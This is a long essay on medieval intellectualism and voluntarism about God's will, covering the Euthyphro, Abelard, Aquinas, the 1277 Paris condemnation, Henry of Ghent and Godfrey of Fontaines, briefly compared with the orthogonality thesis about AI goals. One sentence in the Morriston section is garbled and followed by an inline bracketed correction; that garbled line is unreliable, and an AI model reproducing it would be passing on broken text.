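# Medieval intellectualism and voluntarism about God's will, and the orthogonality thesis about AI

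## Plato's question and the terms of the scholastic dispute

Intellectualism and voluntarism are historians' names for two medieval views about how knowing what is good relates to wanting it. The scholastics, who taught theology and philosophy in the schools and universities of Latin Europe from the twelfth century on, held that every thinking being has an intellect and a will. The intellect is the power to know and judge, including judging what is good. The will is the power to want and choose in light of what the intellect presents. Intellectualists held that the will follows the intellect's judgement of what is good, while voluntarists held that the will determines itself, so no judgement, however clear, settles what it chooses. They argued about people and angels as well as God, but God was the hardest case, since he knows everything and nothing tempts or hinders him. Some voluntarists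 added that God's will makes right things right.

There is a similar argument about artificial intelligence. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Some people who reject the thesis expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see what is good and to want it for that reason. The medieval dispute was about at least two questions, and how closely the AI argument resembles it depends on which question is meant. Plato gave the classic statement of one of them.

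### The argument of the *Euthyphro*

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, from the early fourth century BC, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a hired man. The man had killed one of the family's slaves, and the father tied him up and sent for advice on what to do with him, but he died in his bonds. Euthyphro is sure that the gods approve of the prosecution, so Socrates asks him what piety is. In the Loeb translation in the Perseus online library, Euthyphro answers that the pious (translated as "holy") is whatever is dear to the gods.

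Socrates first points out that the Greek gods quarrel. People can settle disputes about number by arithmetic and disputes about weight by weighing, so the disputes that make enemies must be about right and wrong. The same act, such as punishing a father, might then please Zeus and offend Cronus, and would be both pious and impious. Euthyphro amends his answer to say that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro does not understand the question, so Socrates explains it.

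1. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it. Nobody carries it because it is already a carried thing. The same goes for leading and seeing.
2. Loving works the same way. What is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it, and they do not love it because it is dear to them.
3. The gods love the pious because it is pious. Its piety is their reason.
4. Suppose that "pious" and "dear to the gods" mean the very same thing, so that either phrase can replace the other. Swap them in step 3, and the gods love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, which contradicts step 2. Swap them in step 2, and the pious is pious because the gods love it, which contradicts step 3.
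5. So the two differ. Euthyphro has named something that happens to piety, the gods' love of it, and has not said what piety is.

The gods may still love every pious act and nothing else. Socrates denies only that their love makes the acts pious, and this conclusion depends on step 3. He gives no argument for that step, and Euthyphro simply agrees to it. Someone could accept all the grammar about carrying and seeing and still reply that divine love comes first, with no prior piety for it to respond to. The later debate is largely about whether anyone can say this about God and accept the consequences.

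### One God instead of many

Belief in a single God removes the problem of gods who disagree, but not the second problem. The scholastics had no Latin translation of the *Euthyphro*, but the problem can arise without the dialogue. Around 1702, Leibniz stated its monotheist form, which is the grounding question. He wrote that everyone agrees that whatever God wills is good and just, but that it remains open whether it is good because God wills it or whether God wills it because it is good.

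If God wills something because it is good, then there is a standard that God did not make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) collects the arguments that lead theologians to reject this answer, and two of them start from the premise that God cannot do wrong. If wrongness does not depend on him, then something other than God limits his power and his freedom. Defenders of an independent standard usually reply that basic moral truths resemble truths of logic, and that God is not weak because he cannot make a contradiction true.

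The opposite answer, theological voluntarism, is that some act of God's will, such as a command, makes things right or obligatory. This view faces two objections. First, calling God good seems to mean only that he lives up to a standard he set for himself. According to the entry, this may be an admirable kind of resoluteness, but it is hardly what worshippers have in mind. Second, if every reason for acting depends on God's will, no reason can guide that will, and morality rests on something arbitrary. God could just as well have commanded cruelty, which would then be a duty.

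Most present-day defenders reply by claiming less. Robert Adams, William Alston and, in his later work, Philip Quinn use God's will to explain obligation but not goodness. God can then be just and benevolent in a sense that does not depend on his commands, and these traits give him reasons to command some things and not others. The reply works reasonably well, but if goodness does not depend on God's will, it is no longer obvious why obligation should. Adams answers that obligation is social by nature and arises when someone makes a demand, while being good or virtuous requires no such demand. Some critics also object that even if a loving God could never command torture, the theory implies that torture would be obligatory if he did, and they think this implication alone is reason enough to reject it.

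A third answer, shared by Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas, is that God is himself the good, so he neither consults a standard nor invents one. Other things are good by resembling him. Adams, who is a voluntarist about obligation, also explains goodness as likeness to God. Alston compared God to the metal bar in France that once served as the standard metre. A thing was a metre long if it matched the bar, and it made no sense to ask what earlier standard the bar itself met. Wes Morriston objected that one can still ask whether God is good because he is loving and just, or whether those qualities are good because he has them.

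Morriston's objection seems fair to me-free theology and to philosophy alike, but it bears only on where goodness comes from.

[Correction: the sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Morriston's objection is a fair one, but it bears only on where goodness comes from."]

The third answer also makes it easy to see why God would will the good, since he only has to will according to his own nature, but it gives no reason to expect any other mind to will the good.

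### Intellect and will

In *Tom Pink on the Will*, an episode of Peter Adamson's podcast *History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps*, the philosopher Tom Pink gives two reasons why the medievals thought people have a will as well as desires and emotions. First, decisions respond to reasons in a way that hunger and fear do not. Someone deliberates, concludes that she ought to act, and decides to. Second, decisions seem to be under a person's control. Anger comes over her, but it is up to her whether she raises her hand and whether she decides to raise it.

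Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), the Dominican friar whom historians usually take as the model intellectualist, calls the will a rational appetite in *The Objects of the Will*, a question of his *Summa theologiae*. By appetite he means any inclination towards something. Some inclinations follow from what a thing is, but those of animals and people follow from what they perceive or think, and so aim at what seems good to them. A person can will something only if they take it to be good, though they may be mistaken. In *Of The Appetitive Powers In General*, from an earlier part of the same work, Aquinas adds that through this appetite a person wants individual things under a general description. They can want something because it is good, or hate every kind of thief, and can want goods that the senses cannot perceive.

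The doctrine of rational appetite uses "good" in a weak sense, in which even a thief wills the money as something good to have. The doctrine alone is therefore compatible with wicked wills. To conclude that a perfectly wise being must be good, one also has to assume that a perfect intellect makes no mistakes about what is worth wanting, and that the will cannot act against the intellect's judgment. The scholastics disagreed mostly about the second assumption.

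The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* traces the intellectualist side to Aristotle, for whom desire follows opinion and thinking is the starting point. The voluntarist side goes back to Augustine, who reflected on the pears he stole as a boy and on the angels who sinned. He concluded that the will can choose what the intellect rejects, and that nothing but the will itself causes it to do so. Voluntarists such as Henry of Ghent, a Paris theologian of the later thirteenth century, liked to compare the will to a lord and the intellect to a servant who carries a lamp in front of him, showing the possible roads from which the lord picks one. An intellectualist would make the intellect the lord and the will his lieutenant.

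Adamson gives the example of someone who weighs everything up and judges it best not to eat a chocolate cake. On the voluntarist account, she can hold that judgement and eat the cake anyway. An intellectualist has to say that the judgement gave way, perhaps because "this is delicious" pushed "I am on a diet" out of view. Both accounts fit an ordinary dieter well enough, so her case is a poor test between them. The intellectualist's explanation could not apply to God, because nothing is ever pushed out of God's view. Nor could a medieval thinker easily say that freedom consists in choosing between reason and passion, because, as Adamson notes, a purely rational being such as God would then have no freedom.

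According to the encyclopedia, no single account of intellect and will united all intellectualists or all voluntarists. Historians sort thinkers by their answers to several questions, including whether intellect or will is the higher power, whether the will moves itself, and whether it can act against judgement. Adamson calls the result a continuum, since nearly everyone gave both powers a real role. Pink thinks the two camps even shared a theory of action, and disagreed about what it is for an action to be free.

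### Two questions under one name

The motivation question is whether the will can refuse what the intellect sees to be good or, more generally, whether a mind that fully knows what is good must will it. Answering the grounding question does not settle the motivation question, so the answers to the two can be combined in four ways.

| | Full knowledge of the good brings the will with it | Full knowledge of the good leaves the will free to refuse |
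|---|---|---|
| **God wills things because they are good** | A mind that saw the good completely would want it | A mind could see the good completely and turn away |
| **Things are good because God wills them** | A mind that fully grasped what God has made good would want it | A mind could grasp all of that and still refuse |

The view that God is himself the good belongs in the upper row here, since it does not make his will the source of goodness. In the lower row, the motivation question is substantive only for minds other than God's. If God's willing a thing makes it good, then he wills what is good by definition, and this tells us nothing about his character. The orthogonality thesis concerns the columns. A person can believe in moral truths that no will created and still doubt that a very intelligent machine would care about them.

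Writers often run the two questions together, partly because they share a vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "voluntarism" for an answer to the grounding question, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for a view about how people choose. The two were also linked in the comments on the History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps episode. A listener had read a book by a Benedictine abbot which, according to the listener, traced the idea of morality as a set of arbitrary rules to William of Ockham's belief that the will is indifferent between good and evil. Adamson replied that this belief was not really the source. On his reading, Ockham's point about the will is only that nothing can compel it, and Ockham's view that actions are morally neutral in themselves matters more for the idea of divine command. Adamson did allow that the two ideas might work together,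 since a lawgiver has to supply a moral standard if neither the action nor the agent provides one.

There is also a better reason for the confusion. The arguments from God's power and freedom start from the premise that God cannot do wrong and conclude that his will creates right and wrong. Without that premise, an independent standard would not restrict what he is able to do. So a view about how God's will relates to the good can lead someone towards a view about where the good comes from, even though neither view contains the other.

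### Absolute and ordained power

The medieval cases also use a distinction between God's absolute power and his ordained power. In Matthew's gospel, Christ says at his arrest that he could ask his Father for more than twelve legions of angels, but he does not ask and no angels come. Aquinas uses the verse in *God's Power*, another question of the *Summa*, to show that God can do things he does not do. God's absolute power is his power considered in itself, which extends to whatever involves no contradiction. His ordained power is the same power considered as carrying out what his just will has commanded. God could have sent the angels by his absolute power, but he was not going to, given the course of events he had chosen.

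These are two ways of describing one power, and Aquinas holds that even the wider one, absolute power, does not include the power to act unjustly. A human being can have the strength to do something that no just person would will, because strength and justice are different things in us. In God, he argues, power, will, intellect, wisdom and justice are all the same, so God's power includes only what a just will and a wise intellect could also include.

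Others used the terms differently. The historian Francis Oakley, in *The Absolute and Ordained Power of God and King*, finds two understandings in circulation well before 1300. In the one he ascribes to Aquinas and Ockham, absolute power refers to all the possibilities open to God before he chose an order, most of which he passed over. *A Scotist Way of Distinguishing Between God’s Absolute and Ordained Powers* (2016) says that everyone apparently agrees with this reading of Ockham, which the historian William Courtenay championed. The other understanding came from lawyers, who needed to say what a pope could do beyond his ordinary powers. John Duns Scotus gave it its most influential form. He compared God to a king, or to any free agent who controls the law. Such an agent acts by ordained power when he follows the law he has made, and by absolute power when he acts outside it.

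"By his absolute power God could permit theft" may therefore mean only that he could have set up a world in which theft was allowed, but in the lawyers' sense it means that he could allow it tomorrow.

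## Could God have done anything other than the best? Abelard and Aquinas

### Abelard's argument

More than a century before Aquinas wrote on the subject, Peter Abelard (1079–1142), a logician and theologian who taught in Paris, asked whether God can do anything other than what he does. Abelard concluded that God can act, or refrain from acting, only in the way and at the time that he actually does.

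Bernard of Clairvaux, the Cistercian abbot who led the campaign against Abelard, sent Pope Innocent II a list of Abelard's alleged heresies with extracts from his writings. *Note to the Following Treatise*, an editor's introduction to Bernard's letter, reprints the list, where this thesis comes third. In one extract, Abelard argues from the Trinity that God the Father begot as good a Son as he could, since otherwise he would have given in to envy. By the same reasoning, God makes everything as excellent as he can and holds back no good that he could give. In another extract, Abelard adds that the value of the good moves God to act more than any free decision does. In a third, he argues that anyone who could stop a sin at the right moment and fails to do so consents to it, so he cannot see how God could have the power to stop the sins he allows without sharing in them.

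For example, suppose God healed a sick child on Tuesday. If Monday had been better, he would have healed her then, so Monday was worse. A God who cannot be less than perfectly good cannot choose the worse day, so he could not have healed her on Monday. The argument assumes that one of the two days was better, and that God can do only what he has the best reason to do.

Abelard's view is the strictest form of intellectualism about God. An ordinary intellectualist says that God never wills against his judgement of what is good. Abelard adds that God always judges one option to be best and can choose only that one.

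Beukes (2011), in *‘God kan net doen wat God wel doen’* (Afrikaans for "God can only do what God does do"), compares Abelard with the Megarians, a school of ancient Greek logicians. One of them, Diodorus Cronus, held that something is possible only if it is happening now or will happen at some time. Abelard reaches a similar conclusion, but in the extracts on Bernard's list he argues from God's goodness, so an opponent cannot answer him without discussing goodness.

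The Council of Sens condemned Abelard's errors in 1140, before many French bishops and King Louis VII. The bishops passed no sentence on Abelard himself, because he had appealed to Rome, but the pope then ordered his imprisonment and the burning of his books. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, this was the second council that Bernard had organised against him, and the first had made him burn one of his own books. Abelard complained that some of the errors on the list were not his. This one was his, since Beukes finds the same thesis in the *Theologia Scholarium*, one of Abelard's later works. But the condemnation did not refute Abelard's argument, and Bernard cared more about what Abelard had written on the Trinity, grace and the person of Christ. Later theologians had to explain what was wrong with the argument.

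### What God has to will

Aquinas agreed with Abelard that God never acts against wisdom. He denied that this leaves God only one thing to do.

Aquinas argues early in his discussion of God's will in *The Summa Theologica* (1947), translated by the English Dominicans, that God must have a will because he has an intellect. Will follows intellect, since whatever can understand the good also has a rational appetite for it. Aquinas says this doesn't imply that God lacks anything, because the will also loves and enjoys what it already has. God's will always has its object, because that object is his own goodness, which is the same thing as God.

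Aquinas then asks whether God necessarily wills everything that he wills, and distinguishes two kinds of necessity. A human being is necessarily an animal, because that is part of what a human being is. Socrates is necessarily sitting only on the supposition that he sits, since he could have stood.

God wills his own goodness with the first kind of necessity. He cannot will to be anything but good, just as human beings cannot help wanting to be happy. He wills everything else for the sake of this goodness, which Aquinas compares to the way people choose means to an end. Someone who wants to stay alive has to want food, and someone who wants to cross the sea has to want a ship, but a traveller who could make her journey on foot does not have to want a horse. Likewise, God does not have to will creatures, because his goodness is complete without them. If anything, they matter less to his end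 than the horse does to hers, since a horse would make her journey easier, while creatures add nothing to God's perfection. Once God has willed to create something, he cannot fail to will it, because his will does not change. But this is only the kind of necessity by which Socrates must be sitting while he sits.

By contrast, God knows necessarily whatever he knows. Aquinas explains that knowledge concerns things as they exist in the knower, while the will is directed at things as they exist in themselves, and no creature has to exist in itself. So even on an intellectualist account, complete knowledge does not determine everything a mind wills.

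In *Question Twenty-Three*, from his earlier disputed questions on truth, Aquinas also explains why a mind has options. The plan of a house in a builder's mind does not depend on whether the house exists, or on many details of how he might build it. He therefore remains free to build it or not, and to build it one way or another. If the house were in him as a physical form, it would incline him in a single direction, as the nature of a material thing does. So for Aquinas freedom requires an intellect, whereas a voluntarist worries that the intellect's judgement might take away the will's freedom.

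God's will is reliably good because he cannot help wanting his own goodness, which is the source of all other goodness. The premise that will follows intellect does not explain this, since it is also true of thieves. Human beings cannot help wanting their own happiness, but they are often wrong about what will bring it, and Aquinas thought that even angels could choose wrongly.

### Wisdom as God's law

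In *The Justice and Mercy of God*, a slightly later question of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that God's freedom about creatures does not let him treat them however he likes. He is answering the objection that someone who does whatever he pleases is not acting justly, and that Saint Paul wrote that God does everything according to the counsel of his will. Aquinas replies that the object of the will is the good as the intellect perceives it, so God cannot will anything that his wisdom does not approve. This wisdom is like a law of justice for God. He has no one above him to give him a law, as people do, so he is "a law unto Himself".

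God doesn't owe anyone anything in the way a buyer owes a seller, since nobody gave him anything first. His justice is like that of a ruler who gives each subject what suits their place. Aquinas says, for example, that human beings are due hands, but he derives this debt from God's debt to himself to see that creatures fulfil what his wisdom and will require.

*Question Twenty-Three* contains a stronger statement, in answer to whether justice among creatures depends simply on God's will. One argument that it does uses a maxim of Roman law, that whatever pleases the prince has the force of law. Aquinas grants that a prince can force people to obey his will merely because it is his, but says that the prince's will is just only when reason guides it. He argues that justice is a kind of correctness, which requires a rule. The will cannot be the first rule, because the intellect supplies a rule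 for the will. The first source of justice is therefore God's wisdom, which gives things their due proportion to one another and to him. Aquinas calls it "blasphemous" to say that justice depends simply on God's will, because that would mean God wills without following the order of wisdom.

This is Aquinas's answer to the grounding question, but he also identifies God's will with God's intellect, so it is hard to see how justice could depend on one and not the other. He replies that wisdom comes first in our way of understanding God. A voluntarist could fairly object that this distinction is too fine to support a charge of blasphemy. The identity does help Aquinas answer the complaint that an independent standard would limit God, since when God follows his wisdom, only God directs him. The priority of wisdom also means that "because God wanted it" can never be the whole explanation of why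 something is just, and Aquinas relied on this when he discussed Abraham and the commandments.

Whether creatures exist at all does depend simply on God's will. Justice means giving what is due, and nothing is due to someone who does not exist. But once God makes a human being, his wisdom requires that she have what her nature calls for. So Aquinas can hold both that nobody had a right to be created and that God cannot treat his creatures unjustly.

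### Other worlds and better ones

In *God's Power*, Aquinas describes an opinion that closely matches Abelard's, though he names nobody. Some people, he says, think God's power extends only to the present course of things, because God does nothing outside the order of his wisdom and justice. Aquinas accepts that God does nothing outside that order, but denies that only one order could be wise. A wise maker bases his plan on his purpose. If what he makes fits that purpose exactly, only one plan is wise. God's purpose is his own goodness, which immeasurably exceeds anything he could create, so no single arrangement of creatures fits it exactly.

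Aquinas also finds an ambiguity in the claim that God can do only what is fitting and just. It could mean that God can do only what is fitting as things now stand, which is false. Or it could mean that whatever God can do would be fitting if he did it, which is true. In the example of the sick child, healing her on Monday may not fit the order God chose, in which he heals her on Tuesday, but it would have fitted a different order he could have chosen.

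Aquinas replies separately to the argument from envy. Augustine had written that God would have been envious if he could have begotten a Son equal to himself and chose not to. An objector in the *Summa* argues, as Abelard had, that God would likewise be envious if he could have made creatures better and chose not to. Aquinas answers that the cases differ because it belongs to the nature of a son to equal his father when he grows up, but not to the nature of any creature to be better than God made it. So God is not envious when he makes a creature less good than he could have.

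Aquinas thought God could have made better things. God could not improve what a thing essentially is, just as he could not make the number four larger, because a larger number would no longer be four. He could, however, make a particular man wiser or more virtuous, and for anything he has made, he could make something else that is better. Aquinas does say that the universe, given the things now in it, could not be better, because God has ordered them as well as possible. Improving only one of them would spoil that order, as overtightening one string of a harp spoils the sound. But God could have made other things, or added to these, and that universe would have been better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* (2022) concludes that for Aquinas the idea of a best possible world makes no sense.

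Aquinas can therefore say that God could have made a better world but could not have acted better. "Better" can describe either what God makes or how he makes it. God could always make something better than what he has made, but he could not make it in a better way, because he already acts with complete wisdom and goodness.

### Why this world?

Suppose there are three possible worlds. World A is the actual one, with human beings in it. World B has no human beings, but its creatures represent God's goodness just as nobly. World C contains everything in A plus further good things, and is better than A. Why did God make A?

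Many questions about the contents of A have good answers. Aquinas's example is the human hand. God willed people to have hands so that their hands could serve their intellects. He willed them to have intellects so that they would be human, and he willed human beings to exist so that they could enjoy him, or to complete the universe. No further purpose within creation explains why there are human beings, and Aquinas says that a first effect like this depends on God's will alone.

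God's wisdom did not require A rather than B, because B would have represented his goodness just as nobly. Nor did it require C rather than A, even though C is better. If a better alternative were enough to rule out a world, C would rule out A, some still better world D would rule out C, and so on without end, so God could not create anything. If Aquinas is right, then, God cannot follow Abelard's principle that he must make the best. God also did not have to make any of the three worlds, since his goodness would have been complete without them.

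The philosopher William Rowe drew a different lesson from an endless series of ever better worlds. He argued that if God makes A when he could have made C, it is possible to do better than God did, and a being whose conduct could be better is not perfectly good. If Rowe is right, either there is a best world or there is no perfectly good creator. Aquinas's distinction between the thing made and the way of making it offers a reply. In an endless series, a better world is available whichever one God picks, so it is hardly a fault in his choice that he could have picked a better one. However, this reply works only if the goodness of an act does not simply depend on how much good it produces, and someone who thinks it does will side with Rowe.

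### What settles the choice?

If wisdom permits A, B and C, something other than wisdom has to explain why God made A. Aquinas knew the objection from Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, who said that something equally open to two results will produce neither until something else inclines it towards one. If God's will is open in this way, it seems to need a cause outside itself. Aquinas replies that only causes that are contingent by nature need such an outside cause. God's will is necessary in itself, and it "determines itself" towards things that it does not have to will.

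Within the limits set by God's wisdom, Aquinas's reply is close to the voluntarists' account of God. He holds that God's intellect decides which worlds are acceptable, and that God's will selects one of them without any judgement requiring that choice. He is still an intellectualist, because he thinks the will can never choose anything that wisdom doesn't approve.

In *Question 19*, a commentary on this part of the *Summa*, Budziszewski (2024) points out that God looks like an arbitrary tyrant if his will is completely free, and more like Fate than a person if necessity compels it. Aquinas tries to avoid both by saying that God's will has no cause but is still reasonable. When someone works through an argument step by step, understanding the premises causes her to know the conclusion. If she saw the conclusion in the premises at a glance, one piece of knowledge would not cause the other,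 but she would still understand that the conclusion depends on the premises. In the same way, God wills his end and everything directed towards it in one act. He wills hands for the sake of the intellect, but willing the intellect does not cause him to will hands.

This explains how the parts of A fit together, but B would have had reasons of its own. Recent philosophy has a similar problem. Many philosophers hold that God himself, rather than any event or state in him, causes what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* reports Rebekah Rice's objection to this view: if God's own causal power explains his intention to act, it is unclear in what sense he formed the intention for a reason.

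Defenders of Aquinas can answer that a reason may justify a choice without requiring it. The traveller rides because riding is comfortable, and this explains her choice even though she might have walked for the exercise. God made A because A shares in his goodness, and he would have had the same kind of reason for making B. Richard Swinburne, a contemporary philosopher of religion, similarly thinks that God can freely choose between two equally good acts.

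Aquinas's answer explains why God made A, but not why he made A rather than B. This is a real weakness, but it is hard to see how Aquinas could avoid it. If God's wisdom contained a decisive reason for A over B, then a perfectly wise God could not have chosen B, and Abelard would be right. Anyone who wants God to have alternatives has to accept that his reasons do not always settle what he chooses. Leibniz later rejected this, and had to explain how God could still be free.

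### Could God have created nothing?

A second difficulty comes from Aquinas's explanation of why God wills anything besides himself. He argues that natural things seek and keep their own good but also spread it to others as far as they can, and that everything fully developed produces something like itself. He concludes that it therefore belongs much more to God's will to share its goodness "as much as possible".

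Norman Kretzmann, a twentieth-century historian of medieval philosophy, thought this premise commits Aquinas to more than he admits. If goodness by its nature spreads itself, and God is perfectly good by nature, then God had to create something, though he could choose which world to create. Aquinas explicitly denies this. In *Question Twenty-Three*, he says that God is under no necessity regarding the whole of creation. In *God's Power*, he adds that God's power would not be useless even if it produced nothing, because it does not exist for the sake of its effects.

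The best reply on Aquinas's behalf is that he chose his words carefully. He ends the passage about sharing goodness by saying that it befits God for other things to share in his goodness, and what is fitting is not always necessary. It may befit a rich woman to be generous to strangers even if she would do no wrong by keeping her money. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that goodness spreads itself in the way that an end moves someone to act. A good end attracts, but a free agent may decide whether to pursue it through a particular means. Goodness therefore does not have to produce effects as a fire produces heat.

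One could also reply from Christian doctrine that God the Father already communicates his whole goodness to the Son, so God's goodness would spread completely even without creatures. Aquinas says that only the Son, the uncreated Word, is perfectly like God. But this reply depends on the doctrine of the Trinity, which Aquinas thought reason could not prove, so it would not help someone relying only on his philosophical arguments. It also does not quite fit the passage that raises the problem, which is about God sharing his goodness with things other than himself.

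Kretzmann's objection still has some force. Aquinas argues from what natural things do to what God will do "much more", and natural things do not choose whether to spread their goodness. We would expect God's tendency to be stronger than theirs, but on the reply from fittingness he might never have acted on it. Aquinas cannot mean "as much as possible" strictly, because he thinks God could always have made something better, whatever he created. But creating something is within God's power, so the premise may let God choose how much goodness to share without letting him share none. Aquinas's answer is consistent, but Kretzmann's follows more naturally from Aquinas's own premise.

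Even if Kretzmann is right that God had to create something, Abelard's conclusion does not follow, because God could still have made B instead of A.

### Necessity and freedom

On Aquinas's account, God cannot will to be less than good, wise or powerful. He cannot act against his wisdom, so he cannot deny creatures what their natures require, and he cannot change his mind. He is free to choose whether to create, what to create and how good to make it.

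Aquinas thinks that God is free even in willing his own goodness. Following Augustine, he says that force takes away freedom but a natural inclination does not. Philosophers still disagree about whether freedom requires alternatives. Thomas Flint holds that an agent acts freely only if the situation leaves it possible both to act and not to act. The *Divine Freedom* entry says that only a minority think God's freedom always requires such alternatives. Evan Fales argues instead that God is perfectly free because ignorance, bad reasoning and temptation never keep him from choosing correctly. If Fales is right, a God with only one option could also be perfectly free, which would help Abelard as much as Aquinas.

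Wes Morriston argues against views like Fales's by imagining Bonnie Chance, a person who comes into existence by pure chance with a nature that lets her choose only what reason and morality require. Nothing outside her made her this way. Morriston thinks she is obviously not free, because her nature, rather than she herself, is responsible for her good behaviour. A God whose nature determines what he does would then not be free either.

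Aquinas has a reply to Morriston's objection. He holds that God and God's nature are identical, so if God's nature is responsible for what God does, then God is responsible. The reply works if one accepts the identity, but many philosophers find the identity harder to believe than the conclusion it is used to defend. The reply would not work for Bonnie, because she, like everyone else, has a nature that she did not choose and is not identical with. This difference also makes God a poor model for any other good being.

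Alvin Plantinga calls an action morally significant for someone if it would be wrong to do it and right not to, or vice versa. Aquinas's God is never free with respect to such actions, because all his options are right. Someone who believes that a free will must be able to choose what it knows to be wrong therefore has to base the argument on human beings and angels.

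## Can the will be bad when reason is right? The Paris disputes after 1277

In the 1270s the motivation question became a matter of church discipline, though the disputes were mostly about the human will. On 7 March 1277 Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, banned the teaching of 219 propositions at the university. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, he threatened to excommunicate anyone who taught or listened to them, unless they reported themselves within seven days. He accused members of the arts faculty of spreading them but named nobody. Historians usually identify Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia as the main targets. Roland Hissette searched their known works and three anonymous ones, and could trace only 79 of the propositions to them, some only tentatively.

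In the order that the historian Pierre Mandonnet later gave them, sixteen of the propositions concern human freedom. The original list carries the bishop's Latin name. Stephanus, in *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque*, rejected these claims, among others:

- If reason is right, the will is right too (article 130).
- A person's knowledge necessitates their will, just as an animal's knowledge necessitates its appetite (article 159).
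- The will necessarily pursues what reason firmly believes, and cannot hold back from what reason dictates (article 163).
- The rational soul can go either way only because it knows opposites (article 173).
- Once someone has concluded what to do, their will is no longer free, and the law punishes people only to correct ignorance and to teach others (article 158).

Williams points out in *John Duns Scotus* that Aquinas had arguably taught articles 163 and 173. Article 173 resembles his argument that the builder is free because he has the plan of the house in his mind. But Aquinas had died three years before the condemnation and had taught theology, not arts, and scholars still disagree about whether Tempier meant to condemn him.

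Tempier gave two reasons for rejecting article 130. First, it contradicts Augustine's comment on a psalm whose speaker longs to desire, and so presumably does not yet desire as he should. Second, it implies that people need only knowledge, not God's grace, to have a right will. Tempier called this the error of Pelagius, Augustine's opponent in the dispute over grace.

### The masters' proposition

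Within eight years, the Paris masters of theology approved a proposition that looks very much like article 130. Kent (2007), in *Evil in Later Medieval Philosophy*, gives two versions of it. The shorter version is that "there is no evil in the will unless there is error in reason". The longer version requires error "or at least some lack of knowledge".

The proposition came from Giles of Rome, a young theologian whom Tempier investigated separately in March 1277. Giles refused to recant and left the university. On the traditional account, the masters accepted his proposition when he returned in 1285. Robert Wielockx argued that they had already accepted it in March 1277, while considering the charges against Giles, and reaffirmed it in 1285. Ludwig Hödl replied that the only clear witness to the 1277 acceptance, John of Pouilly, wrote some thirty years later and probably confused two meetings.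 No surviving text mentions the proposition before 1285, although Aquinas's defenders would have found it useful. This is an argument from silence, but it makes the later date more likely.

By condemning article 130, Tempier implied that a man can steal a purse while his reason is free of error. The shorter version of the masters' proposition rules this out, because "if the will is bad, reason is in error" is equivalent to "if reason is right, the will is right", as long as "right" means only the absence of evil or error. The longer version is easier to reconcile with the condemnation, because the thief's reason could be free of error but incomplete. He might believe nothing false, yet give no thought to what the loss will mean to the owner.

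Some contemporaries said that the bishop's articles had to be interpreted in light of the masters' proposition. Henry of Ghent had a personal interest in reconciling the two, because he had advised Tempier on the articles and attended the meeting that accepted the proposition. At Christmas 1286 he argued that the proposition means only that error or ignorance always accompanies a bad will, not that it makes the will bad. Smoke might likewise accompany every fire without causing any.

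Henry's solution is better than it may look. Tempier objected, on grounds of grace, to the idea that knowledge makes the will right, and Henry's reading of the proposition avoids that idea. But Henry conceded much to the intellectualists. If error or ignorance accompanies every bad will, a mind free of both never has a bad will. This would apply to God, although it would not show that his knowledge keeps his will good.

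### Henry of Ghent on the will as master

Henry was a voluntarist before the condemnation of 1277, so the condemnation did not make him one. In 1276 he held his first quodlibet, a public disputation in which the audience could ask about anything (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Henry of Ghent*). Someone asked him whether the will or the intellect is the higher power. In *Henry of Ghent on the Primacy of the Will*, he answered that the will is higher, partly because love of God is better than knowledge of God. He argued that when someone knows a thing, a likeness of it forms in her mind, and the likeness can be no better than the mind it is in. When she loves a thing, her will goes out to the thing itself. Henry accepted that the order is reversed for things lower than the soul, so it is nobler to know a stone than to love it.

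This argument ranks the two powers, but it does not show that the will can act against reason. To show that, Henry distinguished two ways of moving something. Reason moves a person only metaphorically, by showing her an end worth pursuing. The will moves reason in the stronger sense, as an agent that makes something happen. It can order reason to think about a subject or to stop, just as the master in the comparison can send away the servant who carries the lamp.

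The comparison also suggests how a bad will could accompany ignorance without being caused by it. A man who wants the purse may stop himself from thinking about its owner. An intellectualist can reply that he stops because he has judged, perhaps in a moment, that the thought is unpleasant and not worth having. Henry answered that the will needs no such judgement because it moves itself. He also held that the will is free to choose against reason's final judgement about what to do.

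### Godfrey of Fontaines on the object as known

Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught theology at Paris from 1285 until about 1303, thought that nothing could move itself in the way Henry described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Godfrey of Fontaines* traces his objection to the principle that a thing cannot actually have a quality while it is only capable of having it. Cold water can become hot, but it cannot heat itself, because it would already need the heat it lacks. Godfrey refused to make an exception for spiritual things, so he held that a will that does not yet want something cannot make itself want it. An animal can move itself because one part of it moves another, but the will has no parts.

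The object, as the intellect knows it, therefore moves the will. For example, a sick woman thinks about her illness and comes to see health as good. Health as she thinks of it causes her to want it, and health as a condition she hopes to reach is the goal of her wanting. She then deliberates about how to get well and concludes that, all things considered, she should use a certain ointment. Godfrey held that she cannot choose anything else unless she deliberates again and reaches a different conclusion.

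He gave two further arguments for this. First, if she refused the ointment while still judging it the way to health, she would both want health and not want it. Second, the object of her will is whatever her reasoning has presented as the thing to choose, so a choice against that conclusion would have no object.

Godfrey's opponents objected that this makes her thoughts, and not her, responsible for what she does. He replied that she controls her choices by controlling her deliberation, because she can dwell on some considerations and set others aside. He even argued that Henry's theory would make people less free. If the will moved itself directly, deliberation would have no role, and the will would be like the tendency of a thing that acts without knowledge.

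This last argument is good against a will that ignores reason altogether, but Henry holds that reason informs the will before the will decides. Godfrey's own account of control also has a problem. When the sick woman dwells on the cost of the ointment, something must have led her to dwell on it. If it was an earlier thought, we can ask what led to that one, and eventually we reach thoughts that simply came to her.

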